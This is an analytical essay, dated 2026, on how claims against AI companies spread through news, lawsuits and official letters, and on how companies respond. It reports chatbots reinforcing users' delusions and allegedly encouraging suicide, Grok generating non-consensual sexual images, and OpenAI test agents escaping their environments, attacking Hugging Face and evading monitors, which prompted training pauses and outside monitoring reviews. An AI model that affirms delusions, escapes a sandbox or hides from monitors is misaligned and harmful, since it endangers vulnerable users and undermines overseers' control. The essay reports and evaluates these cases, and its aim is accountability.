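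Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the day after the story was published, PPC Land reported. Hawley (2025) asked Meta for every draft and version of the rules by 19 September, and asked who had approved them and how long they had been in effect. Dated drafts would be a good test of Meta's explanation, because a passage that remained through several rounds of editing is unlikely to be a mistake.

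On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and nine other companies in a letter, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). A footnote credits Reuters, and nothing in the letter suggests that the attorneys general had obtained Meta's rules themselves. A second footnote, on sexualized celebrity chatbots, cites a letter that many of the same attorneys general had sent to Meta in May.

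The description of Meta's rules became harsher as it passed from one document to the next:

| Document | What Meta allegedly allowed |
|---|---|
| Meta's rules, as Reuters described them | Romantic or sensual chats with children; in a separate example, a compliment about an eight-year-old's body |
| The attorneys general's letter | Assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight |
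| Tennessee's press release | "Sexualized roleplay" with children as young as eight |

The attorneys general put the words about flirting in quotation marks, but in the Reuters story those words are the reporter's summary of what Meta had removed. They then added the age from a separate example. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025) also changed "romantic" to "sexualized", although the rules Reuters quoted distinguished between the two for children under 13. What Meta had approved was bad enough without these changes, which give the company an easy way to dispute a mostly true accusation.

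### The former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a friend-of-the-court brief in Musk v. Altman. Such briefs let outsiders give a judge information or arguments. The former employees argued that the nonprofit's control over the business was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company's leaders had told them so and had used the promise of that control to recruit them. They warned that without it, the business would be tempted to cut corners on safety.

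The twelve knew firsthand what their managers had told them, so their account of the recruiting promises is the strongest part of the brief. The warning about cutting corners was a prediction that other people could make just as well. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, also accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he had known about the exit agreements. Markov could describe what Altman told employees, but to show what Altman knew, he would need something like the papers Vox had published a year earlier. His accusation therefore adds less to Vox's reporting than it first appears.

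The authors' financial interests differed. Vox reported that OpenAI's employees often receive most of their pay in equity. A former employee who still held some would probably gain from a restructuring that made the company more attractive to investors, so opposing it could cost them money. Others had joined a competitor, which gave them a reason to want OpenAI to struggle. Markov worked at Anthropic by then. OpenAI noted in its reply that some of the twelve worked there and that Anthropic already had the corporate form OpenAI was planning to adopt. It also insisted that its nonprofit would remain. To weigh the brief properly, a reader would need to know what equity each author still held and who employed them.

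That same month, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the restructuring, Fortune reported. Some of these nine may also be among the twelve. Counting documents overstates the number of critics because some people took part more than once. Stuart Russell, who signed this letter, later became one of Musk's paid experts, and Rosie Campbell, who joined the brief, testified at the trial.

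### The Wall Street Journal and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account

In 2026, insiders told the Wall Street Journal that some OpenAI employees had wanted to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter months before the attack. Without them, the public might have learned that OpenAI had closed the shooter's account but not that its staff had argued about what to do.

OpenAI replied that the conversations hadn't met its threshold for calling the police, so it doesn't dispute that it identified the account and made no report. The strength of the reviewers' objections is less clear, because readers who know the sources only as whistleblowers can't tell whether they took part in the discussion or heard about it afterwards. After eight deaths, a person who remembers arguing for calling the police also has an understandable reason to remember arguing forcefully.

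### What the law lets insiders say

Almost every technology company makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and AI developers have good reason to, because they have to protect their model weights and the details of their security. A non-disparagement clause goes further because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. Neither kind of contract can lawfully stop someone from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities. Federal law also protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection doesn't cover giving the secret to a reporter.

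In June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox's first article, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. Six of them didn't give their names. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the New York Times on the group's complaints that OpenAI put profit and growth first and used hardball tactics to keep workers quiet. The letter asked companies to:

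- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks
- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed

They mainly argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about weren't illegal. An employee who thought a model was being tested carelessly might have no legal protection for reporting it. The signers partly accepted the objection that a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to publish. They wanted trade secrets protected and thought staff should first use a confidential channel if an adequate one existed. The letter had no legal force, so companies could choose whether to agree.

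Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company can't punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

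The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. If a tester shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway.

SB 53's protection has large gaps. It would probably cover a safety tester at OpenAI who told the attorney general that a test environment couldn't hold dangerous agents, but not a contractor who ran the same test. It would rarely help an employee who objected to rules like Meta's for children, because those rules don't risk the mass deaths or enormous damage that the law counts as catastrophic. An older California law fills part of this gap by protecting employees generally when they report a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor.

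SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone for talking to the press. The exit agreements, Meta's rules and the argument over the Tumbler Ridge account all became public through reporters. An attorney general who received the same information could keep it confidential for years while investigating. That might lead to better enforcement, but parents, customers and researchers would know nothing in the meantime.

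### How one fact comes to look like several

One news report can end up looking like several independent sources. A plaintiff's lawyer quotes the report in a complaint, other journalists cover the complaint, and the staff of a scorecard then cite both the report and the coverage of the lawsuit. This has partly happened with Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia cited the Journal's whistleblowers in its lawsuit, which led to more articles. The complaint and the articles all rely on the people who spoke to the Journal for their account of how OpenAI made its decision, so they don't confirm that account independently.

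Collections of criticism can have the same effect. In a story about the "OpenAI Files", an archive compiled by critics of the company, Fortune (2025) repeated remarks by Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, that Altman shouldn't be the one to lead the company to AGI. It also repeated harsh criticism of Altman by Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Karen Hao had reported both, the first in an article in The Atlantic and the second in her book *Empire of AI*. Fortune's story adds no new evidence that the remarks are accurate, though Hao's reporting may be excellent and she may have had many sources. Sutskever's later testimony that he had written a memo accusing Altman of lying does add evidence, because he gave it himself and under oath.

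An official letter may repeat news reports rather than independently confirm them. In September 2025, Rob Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI that it and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. *Too Much Chatter?*, a law firm's summary by Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), describes a letter that repeated the concerns of the 44 attorneys general and cited further news reports. Readers could reasonably take the letter for Bonta and Jennings's own findings, because the two had met OpenAI's lawyers that week and were reviewing the company's restructuring. They could have complicated or even blocked that restructuring, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*.

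The letter's main examples trace back as follows:

| Subject | Where the attorneys general could have read about it | Original evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine's suicide | His parents' complaint and coverage of it | His conversations with ChatGPT |
| A murder-suicide in Connecticut | A Wall Street Journal report | What the Journal's reporters gathered |
| Sexualized chatbot conversations with children | The August letter from 44 attorneys general | Largely Reuters' copy of Meta's rules |

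The radio station WJBC identifies the lawsuit over the teenager's suicide and the Journal report on the Connecticut case. The file name of the copy in Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* (2025) indicates that Bonta and Jennings attached the August letter to their own. Much of that attachment is about Meta, so it contains little about OpenAI's conduct. The September letter is good evidence that two powerful officials were worried and wanted changes, but it doesn't independently confirm that ChatGPT caused any of the three deaths in these two cases.

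News coverage of the letter then dropped some of the caution. The Raines allege that ChatGPT helped their son kill himself, and OpenAI denies having caused his death, but Townhall's first sentence states the Raines' allegation as fact. Townhall also put the number of companies that received the August letter at 12, and 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* put it at 11, but the letter lists 13. The "44 states" in Tennessee's headline were 42 states and two territories.

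By the end of that week, the Raines' complaint, the letter from Bonta and Jennings, and many articles about both were available, but they all relied on the family's account of one set of conversations. OpenAI's answer to the complaint, filed that November, added more than another article could have, because the company had its own copy of the conversations and a strong reason to look for passages that contradicted the family.

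## Comparing one company's record with another's

"Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok, but apparently they have because of ChatGPT," Elon Musk said in a September 2025 deposition that became public before the Musk v. Altman trial, according to The Indian Express' *Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has*. The fact that he was under oath adds little weight, because he couldn't have known whether the claim about Grok was true. His company xAI, which makes Grok, can search its logs for conversations about suicide, but it usually can't learn which users later died. At most, Musk knew that nobody had publicly blamed a death on Grok.

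A year later, there was still little to contradict him. The American law firm Morgan & Morgan says in *Grok Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), a page seeking clients, that as of August there did not appear to be a widely reported suit claiming that Grok had caused a child's suicide. Because the firm is looking for such cases, it would have good reason to mention one.

### How often a clean record happens by chance

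Far more people use ChatGPT than Grok, so more ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the two chatbots were equally dangerous. Suppose that for each of two hypothetical chatbots, the public learns of 2 deaths a year for every 100 million users. The expected number of reported deaths would be 20 a year for a chatbot with 1 billion users and 1 a year for a chatbot with 50 million.

The smaller chatbot's 1 reported death a year is an average, so some years will have two or three and others none. If the deaths are rare and independent of each other, the chance of a year with none is e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number and e is about 2.718. For the smaller chatbot this is e⁻¹, or 37%. In more than one year out of three, its maker could truthfully say that nobody had reported a death, even though its product was just as dangerous as the larger one.

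The number of reported deaths depends as much on how often deaths are reported as on the chatbot's size. If half as many of the deaths linked to the smaller chatbot are reported, the expected number in a year falls to 0.5 and the chance of a year with none rises to 61%.

| Invented example | Expected reported deaths a year | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion users | 20 | 2 in a billion |
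| 50 million users | 1 | 37% |
| 50 million users, half as many deaths reported | 0.5 | 61% |
| 50 million users, twice the danger, half as many deaths reported | 1 | 37% |

If the expected number of deaths for the smaller chatbot were 3 a year, a year with no reported deaths would happen only 5% of the time, so the true figure is probably lower. But 3 deaths among 50 million users is 6 per 100 million, three times the larger chatbot's rate. By the same standard, the smaller company would need three years in a row without a reported death to show that its product was no worse than its rival's. It would also have to show that people were reporting any deaths that occurred.

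Deaths are also often reported months after they happen. In September 2025, Google could probably have said of its chatbot, Gemini, what Musk said of Grok. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, was using Gemini that month and died by suicide on 2 October. His father sued in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the case as apparently the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini. Mint's *Father sues Google after Gemini chatbot allegedly encouraged son to kill himself* reports the father's allegations that his son came to believe the chatbot was his sentient wife, and that it sent him to an airport with knives to intercept a truck. Google replies that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, much as OpenAI replied to Adam Raine's parents.

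### What it means to link a death to a chatbot

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, West Virginia links at least 24 deaths to ChatGPT. Comparing that number with another company's requires knowing what the state means by "linked", because the word can cover very different events. Adam Raine's parents say ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiffs blame OpenAI largely for not calling the police about a user who went on to kill eight other people. A 76-year-old man in New Jersey died after a fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

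A few events can make up much of such a count. The victims of the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings, plus the mother and son who died in the Connecticut murder-suicide, total 12 people. They would be half of a count of 24 that included them all.

Under a loose enough definition, a death could also be counted as "linked" to Grok. According to IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI*, police arrested a man who had allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of his 11-year-old stepdaughter, and he died by suicide two days after his release on bail. Few people would say that he died because of Grok.

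Turning a count into a rate also requires a start date, an end date and the number of people who used the product in between. Even then, the rate would be hard to interpret without an estimate of how many users would have died anyway. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in 2025. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 people in a population of that size would die by suicide each year even without chatbots. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and nationality, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

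OpenAI could use this comparison to argue that 24 deaths is a tiny number. But a list of lawsuits would not show whether a chatbot had raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, which would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year.

The companies have better data than the states do. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a distinct illness, cites OpenAI's estimate that in a given week 0.15% of its users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If xAI and Google published estimates measured the same way, outsiders could compare how many at-risk people use each chatbot, though they would still have to find out what happened to those people.

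The number of users may also be the wrong thing to divide by. Adam Raine spent hours a day on ChatGPT before he died, and many of the worst cases involve similarly heavy use. A companion app with a few million heavy users could put more people in danger than a search assistant that ten times as many people open once a day. Deaths per hour of conversation might be a fairer measure, but outsiders rarely have the figures to calculate it.

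### Giving every chatbot the same conversation

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal user numbers by testing the chatbots directly. Luke Nicholls, a social psychologist at the City University of New York, ran simulated conversations with five AI models to see how each responded to delusional thinking. Thubron reports in *Grok convinced a man it was sentient* that Grok was the most likely of the five to lead a user into delusion, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude were more likely to lead the user away from it. According to Tangermann's *Grok Convinces Man to Arm Himself*, Nicholls told the BBC that Grok would jump into role play "with zero context".

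A larger comparison, *DelusionEval* (2026), had similar results. On its four measures of delusional behavior, Grok 4.20 scored between 62 and 85 and Claude Opus 4.7 between 12 and 52, where higher scores mean more of the behavior. Google's models mostly fell in between, though two scored slightly worse than Grok on one measure. The gap between Grok and Claude depends heavily on the measure. On one measure of sycophancy, they scored nearly the same, with Grok at 76.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 73.8.

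Tests like these show how a model tends to behave, but not how many people it has harmed. They also apply only to the version tested. GPT-5.2's good results don't help OpenAI much in the Raine case, because Adam was using GPT-4o, which came out more than a year before GPT-5.2.

Chat logs from people who were harmed have the opposite weakness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 users, and 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have been unusually bad for vulnerable people, or it may just have powered the most popular chatbot when these users got into trouble. The study had too little data to tell whether GPT-4o differed from GPT-5, which accounted for 11.8% of the conversations.

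At least one known case fits the test results for Grok. In August 2025, a month before Musk's deposition, Adam Hourican, a man from Northern Ireland, went outside at 3 a.m. with a hammer because a Grok character had told him people were coming in a van to kill him. He had no history of delusions or psychosis. Nobody was there, and he told the BBC that if a van had been parked outside, he would have smashed its front window.

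He wouldn't appear in any count of deaths, and the public knows about him because he recorded many of the conversations and later shared them with reporters. MyJoyOnline's *Musk's AI told me people were coming to kill me*, a reprint of the BBC report, says he was one of 14 people the BBC interviewed about delusions they had after using various AI models. So Musk may have been right that no known suicide involved Grok, even though the chatbot was more likely than its rivals to reinforce a user's delusions.

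### Whether California singled out OpenAI

Outside researchers can't run this kind of comparison on the agents that companies test in their own laboratories, so it is hard to judge OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out.

The complaint is accurate about the suit, which names no developer other than OpenAI. Anthropic has also been investigating break-ins by its own agents. But Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, has also looked into other companies. In January 2026, ten months before he sued OpenAI, his office began investigating sexual images made with Grok. In September, he told TheWrap that his office was looking closely at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

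Other states have taken action against other companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI, in a case that Bloomberg Government describes as a template for other states, and nearly every state took part in the settlement with Meta. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards* describes a letter in which 42 attorneys general asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others for stronger protections. An attorney general can send a letter to every company in the industry with little effort, but has to choose which to sue because a lawsuit can occupy a team of lawyers for years.

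OpenAI is an obvious defendant because of its size. The eight states that sued it in October say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to Arab News. The states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints, so they made closer to one choice of defendant than eight. If all chatbots were equally harmful, about half of the suits should name OpenAI. Eight states choosing independently, each with a 50% chance of picking it, would all do so only once in 256 tries, but a single shared choice would be OpenAI about half the time.

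California also had reasons to start with OpenAI that have nothing to do with market share, since hundreds of its agents joined the Hugging Face attack and the victim noticed before the company did. To decide whether Anthropic, Google or Meta deserved the same treatment, a regulator would want to know:

- how many outside systems their agents entered, and what they did there
- how long the developer took to notice
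- whether the developer or the victim reported it first
- which tests the developer stopped afterwards, and what it changed before resuming them

The total number of incidents would be a poor substitute for these facts, since it depends partly on how hard each company looks. For example, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, received more than 1.5 million linked to generative AI in 2025. IBTimes UK reports that after the center excluded automated reports that contained nothing investigators could act on, just over 7,000 involved users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material. That is about one in 200 of the original total. A company that automatically reported everything could look far worse than a competitor that reported only the useful cases, even if people used their products in the same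 way.

### The images made with Grok

The strongest evidence against xAI is the sexualized images Grok made of real people. In January 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, could post a photograph of someone and ask Grok to show them in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, and the site filled with images of people who hadn't consented, some of them reportedly minors. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days.

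California opened an official investigation on 14 January, and the European Union opened another. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding stronger action. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that lawyers filed a class action in a federal court in California the same day. The suit accuses the company of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to profit from it. Virginia and Oregon also sued later.

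This happened much faster than in the ChatGPT cases, partly because anyone on X could see the images. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations only after he died. A company will therefore attract attention sooner if its product fails in public than if it fails in private, regardless of which failure does more damage.

Grok's official account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". According to IBTimes UK, Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made with the chatbot. Like his remark about suicide, this described what he had heard and gave little evidence of what had happened. In July, lawyers in another proposed class action against xAI alleged that the man who later died by suicide had made about 7,000 sexual images and videos of his stepdaughter from a single photograph, over several months.

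That case also shows why it helps to separate detecting a problem from responding to it. The plaintiffs themselves say that xAI detected the man, because one of his prompts triggered a report to the national center. They complain that the report included only the original photograph, not the generated images or his IP address, and that this delayed the police. No court has ruled on these claims.

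In another case, xAI blamed a user and sued him. It called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and accused the man of using misleading prompts to get past its safeguards, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. The argument resembles OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, and both are weaker if the company could have predicted the misuse. After January, xAI had good reason to expect that people would use Grok to make illegal images.

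It is more useful to compare the companies on one kind of harm at a time, because there is no sensible way to add these harms to the others and rank the companies. A ranking would require deciding how many humiliating images equal one death, or how a break-in at Hugging Face compares with either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F and OpenAI a C, but those grades also reflect published policies and answers to a survey that xAI didn't complete.

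### Who attracts attention

Even for one kind of harm, which cases become known depends on who looked for them. Tangermann notes that most of the scrutiny over chatbots and mental health has focused on OpenAI and Character.AI, even though the City University study found Grok especially prone to affirming delusions. Once newspapers have reported several deaths involving ChatGPT, a grieving family is more likely to search for ChatGPT conversations, while a family whose child used a less famous chatbot may never think to look. A reporter who hears about another ChatGPT case is also more likely to recognize the pattern.

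The cases that support groups collect have a similar bias. The Human Line Project, a group for people who say AI has harmed them psychologically, had gathered 414 cases in 31 countries by the time of the BBC's report. Because people choose whether to come forward, the cases can show that a problem exists in many places but not how common it is or which company's users suffer from it most.

Lawyers then choose among the cases that come to light. They prefer a defendant that can pay a large award, a complete set of chat logs, and a legal theory that has already survived a motion to dismiss. Each successful suit makes the next one against the same company cheaper, since the lawyers can reuse their research and sometimes the evidence. So a company that has faced thirty suits may have caused more harm than one that has faced two, or it may just have been the first target. Morgan & Morgan's search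 for Grok clients could narrow the gap in the number of suits against OpenAI and xAI even if neither chatbot changes.

### Whether a rival's worse record excuses anything

If Grok really is more dangerous than ChatGPT, OpenAI could fairly use that fact in some arguments. In a negligence case, the jury must decide what a reasonable company would have done, and other companies' conduct is evidence of that. If every developer's test environments had let agents escape, a jury might conclude that nobody yet knew how to build a secure one.

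An entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, as an American appeals court recognized in The T.J. Hooper (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug companies supplied them. The court still held the owners liable because radios were available. A court could reason the same way about AI developers if secure test environments were available and the developers had all skipped them to save time.

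A rival's better record is usually more informative than a worse one because it shows what is possible. If GPT-5.2 and Claude can steer a user away from a delusion that Grok encourages when given the same conversation, xAI will struggle to argue that no chatbot could do better. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about GPT-4o, although OpenAI could answer that it didn't yet know how to build the safer model.

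Competing chatbots also matter when a judge decides what to order. Strict limits on ChatGPT might send some teenagers to a chatbot with weaker protections, leaving them worse off. This risk is a good reason for rules that cover every developer, but a weaker reason not to act against OpenAI in the meantime, because a court that waited until it could act against every company at once would rarely act.

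None of these arguments helps a company that broke a specific promise. If OpenAI told the public that it supervised its tests constantly, a court has to compare that statement with OpenAI's own supervision, and Anthropic's failures don't affect whether it was true. Rivals' records would be relevant if the promise were itself a comparison, such as an advertisement for "the safest chatbot for teenagers", because one clearly safer competitor could prove the claim false.

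Musk's comparison had the same limit in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Even if Grok had never contributed to anyone's death, that wouldn't show that OpenAI had misused his donations. Nothing he admitted about xAI under cross-examination could show that OpenAI had tested its models properly, either.

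## How companies respond to scrutiny

Comparing companies can show which did worse on a given harm, but not whether lawsuits, investigations and press coverage make a company behave better afterwards. Developers change their products constantly, so a safeguard introduced after a lawsuit may have been added mostly for other reasons.

Judging whether scrutiny led a company to change its safety practices requires checking how soon the change followed, what reason the company gave, what else could explain it, and whether anyone can show that the company carried it out. If a developer adds a safeguard a week after a lawsuit, but its engineers had scheduled the work months earlier, the suit may have changed only the date of the announcement. If nobody outside the company can examine the safeguard, the public has to rely on the company's claim that it exists.

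### Parental controls after the Raine suit

OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) described plans to identify users under 18 automatically. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) reported the launch of the parental controls on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, change its settings, and choose hours when the teenager can't use the chatbot.

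The timing suggests that the suit mattered, but OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the work "has already been underway". That is plausible, since four weeks is a short time to build and release such a feature from scratch. OpenAI was also under pressure from the 44 attorneys general, who had sent their warning about children the day before the Raines filed. OpenAI probably moved faster because of this attention, but it would take dated product plans to show how much faster, or which critic was responsible.

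Anyone with an account could check that the controls existed by trying them. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, did so that October and got around them within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Many teenagers won't bother to do this, so the controls can still be useful. To find out whether they protect anyone, researchers would need to know how many families use them and what happens to the teenagers in those families, and OpenAI holds most of that information.

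### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Scrutiny had a clearer effect on OpenAI's corporate structure. The company first proposed ending its nonprofit's oversight of the business, then announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) also cited its engagement with the two offices, along with its own deliberation and talks with civic leaders.

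Both sides had reasons to say this, since attorneys general like to claim credit and OpenAI needed them not to object to its plans. Musk, in his lawsuit, and former employees, in their letters, were also pushing for nonprofit control. Still, the two attorneys general had power over the deal, and OpenAI changed the part they were questioning, so there is better evidence that they influenced the company than that the Raine suit influenced its parental controls.

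The final terms of OpenAI's restructuring are public. OpenAI signed California's terms, set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced similar terms the next day. The most detailed public check of the terms is a report by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). Five advocates from Encode and another nonprofit signed the report. They had opposed the restructuring, which makes their favorable findings more credible.

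| Condition | What outsiders knew by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions | The rule is in the company's charter, but the directors' deliberations are private |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | Its chair testified to two formal requests for a delay |
| A second director will serve on the nonprofit's board alone | OpenAI appointed one in September 2026 |
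| OpenAI will keep reducing risks to teenagers | It added protections, though several states call them inadequate |
| The business will report publicly each year on its mission | It had published no report by September, when the first was nearly due |

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, gave the testimony about delays at the Musk v. Altman trial. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority. His sworn account is good evidence that the committee does something, but Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the delays. Some may have come before the agreement, which says the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. On this point, the attorneys general preserved an existing safeguard.

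The new director is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), another critics' review, says OpenAI met this condition "at the last minute", though by its own account he joined about six weeks before the deadline. Its stronger objection is that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards, so they are supposed to put safety first while also running and trying to expand a business.

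Some of the conditions would be hard to break. For example, OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which almost any new feature would satisfy. The agreement gives a San Francisco court authority over disputes, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. It does not require an outside safety audit. Nothing from those meetings has become public, so California's officials may know much more about OpenAI's compliance than the public does.

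### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI slowed or stopped training several times in the months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" level for hacking. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training and new safeguards, such as using AI models more to monitor other models. Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

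In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the attack and the early evidence about Astra. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Astra took no part in the attack, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already required a pause at the critical level, so OpenAI might have slowed down that August even if its agents had never escaped. This is encouraging for published commitments, because the company seems to have kept one even though it meant slowing development.

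Events before the attack suggest that publicity mattered too. Not For Private Gain, drawing on details OpenAI released, reports that the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the hacking test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company therefore continued testing while only its own staff knew of the problem and paused after it became public. The June episode is also better evidence than the Australian portal for California's claim that OpenAI ignored warnings.

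In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and it closed the routes to the internet that they found. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes they could exploit with more effort.

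Nobody outside OpenAI had publicly confirmed these repairs by late October. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into the company between 21 July and 11 August, but they assessed its monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so their review can't show whether the later safeguards work. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses the two groups found in its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

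A more thorough check began in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the 16th, names four outside organizations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Bonta filed California's lawsuit the same day, but the suit can't have caused the agreements, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November. The investigation behind the suit might have encouraged them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents the announcement as following the suit, while OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

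The terms are better than those of the summer review. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn that a gap exists if OpenAI withholds something important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce has only six weeks and is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behavior, so even a good report would leave most of the July failures unexamined.

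### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can also respond to pressure by promising less. Anthropic had pledged to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading AI development and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

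Anthropic's main stated reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals kept going. The company also argued that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for any single company to implement. It replaced the old rule with a promise to report regularly on risk and publish a plan for improving its safeguards.

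The commercial reason is enough to explain the change, since halting a frontier model while competitors continue would cost far more than the maximum fine under SB 53. The timing is also consistent with a legal motive, because the law had taken effect less than two months earlier and made a firm promise to pause legally riskier. But there is no public evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

Anyone can verify this change by comparing the two versions. Its practical effect is harder to judge because Anthropic might have broken the old pledge, although outsiders could then have pointed out the breach.

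### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI used its right to gather evidence in Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy served him at home that August with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was then supporting in the legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and former employees. Both denied that Musk funded them. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

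Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena to Encode routine. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the groups opposing it.

Kwon's explanation accounts for some of OpenAI's requests, because Musk's motives were an issue in the case and secret funding of other critics would have been relevant to them. His explanation is a much weaker reason to demand messages about a state safety bill. Some people at OpenAI were also uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that what was happening "doesn't seem great".

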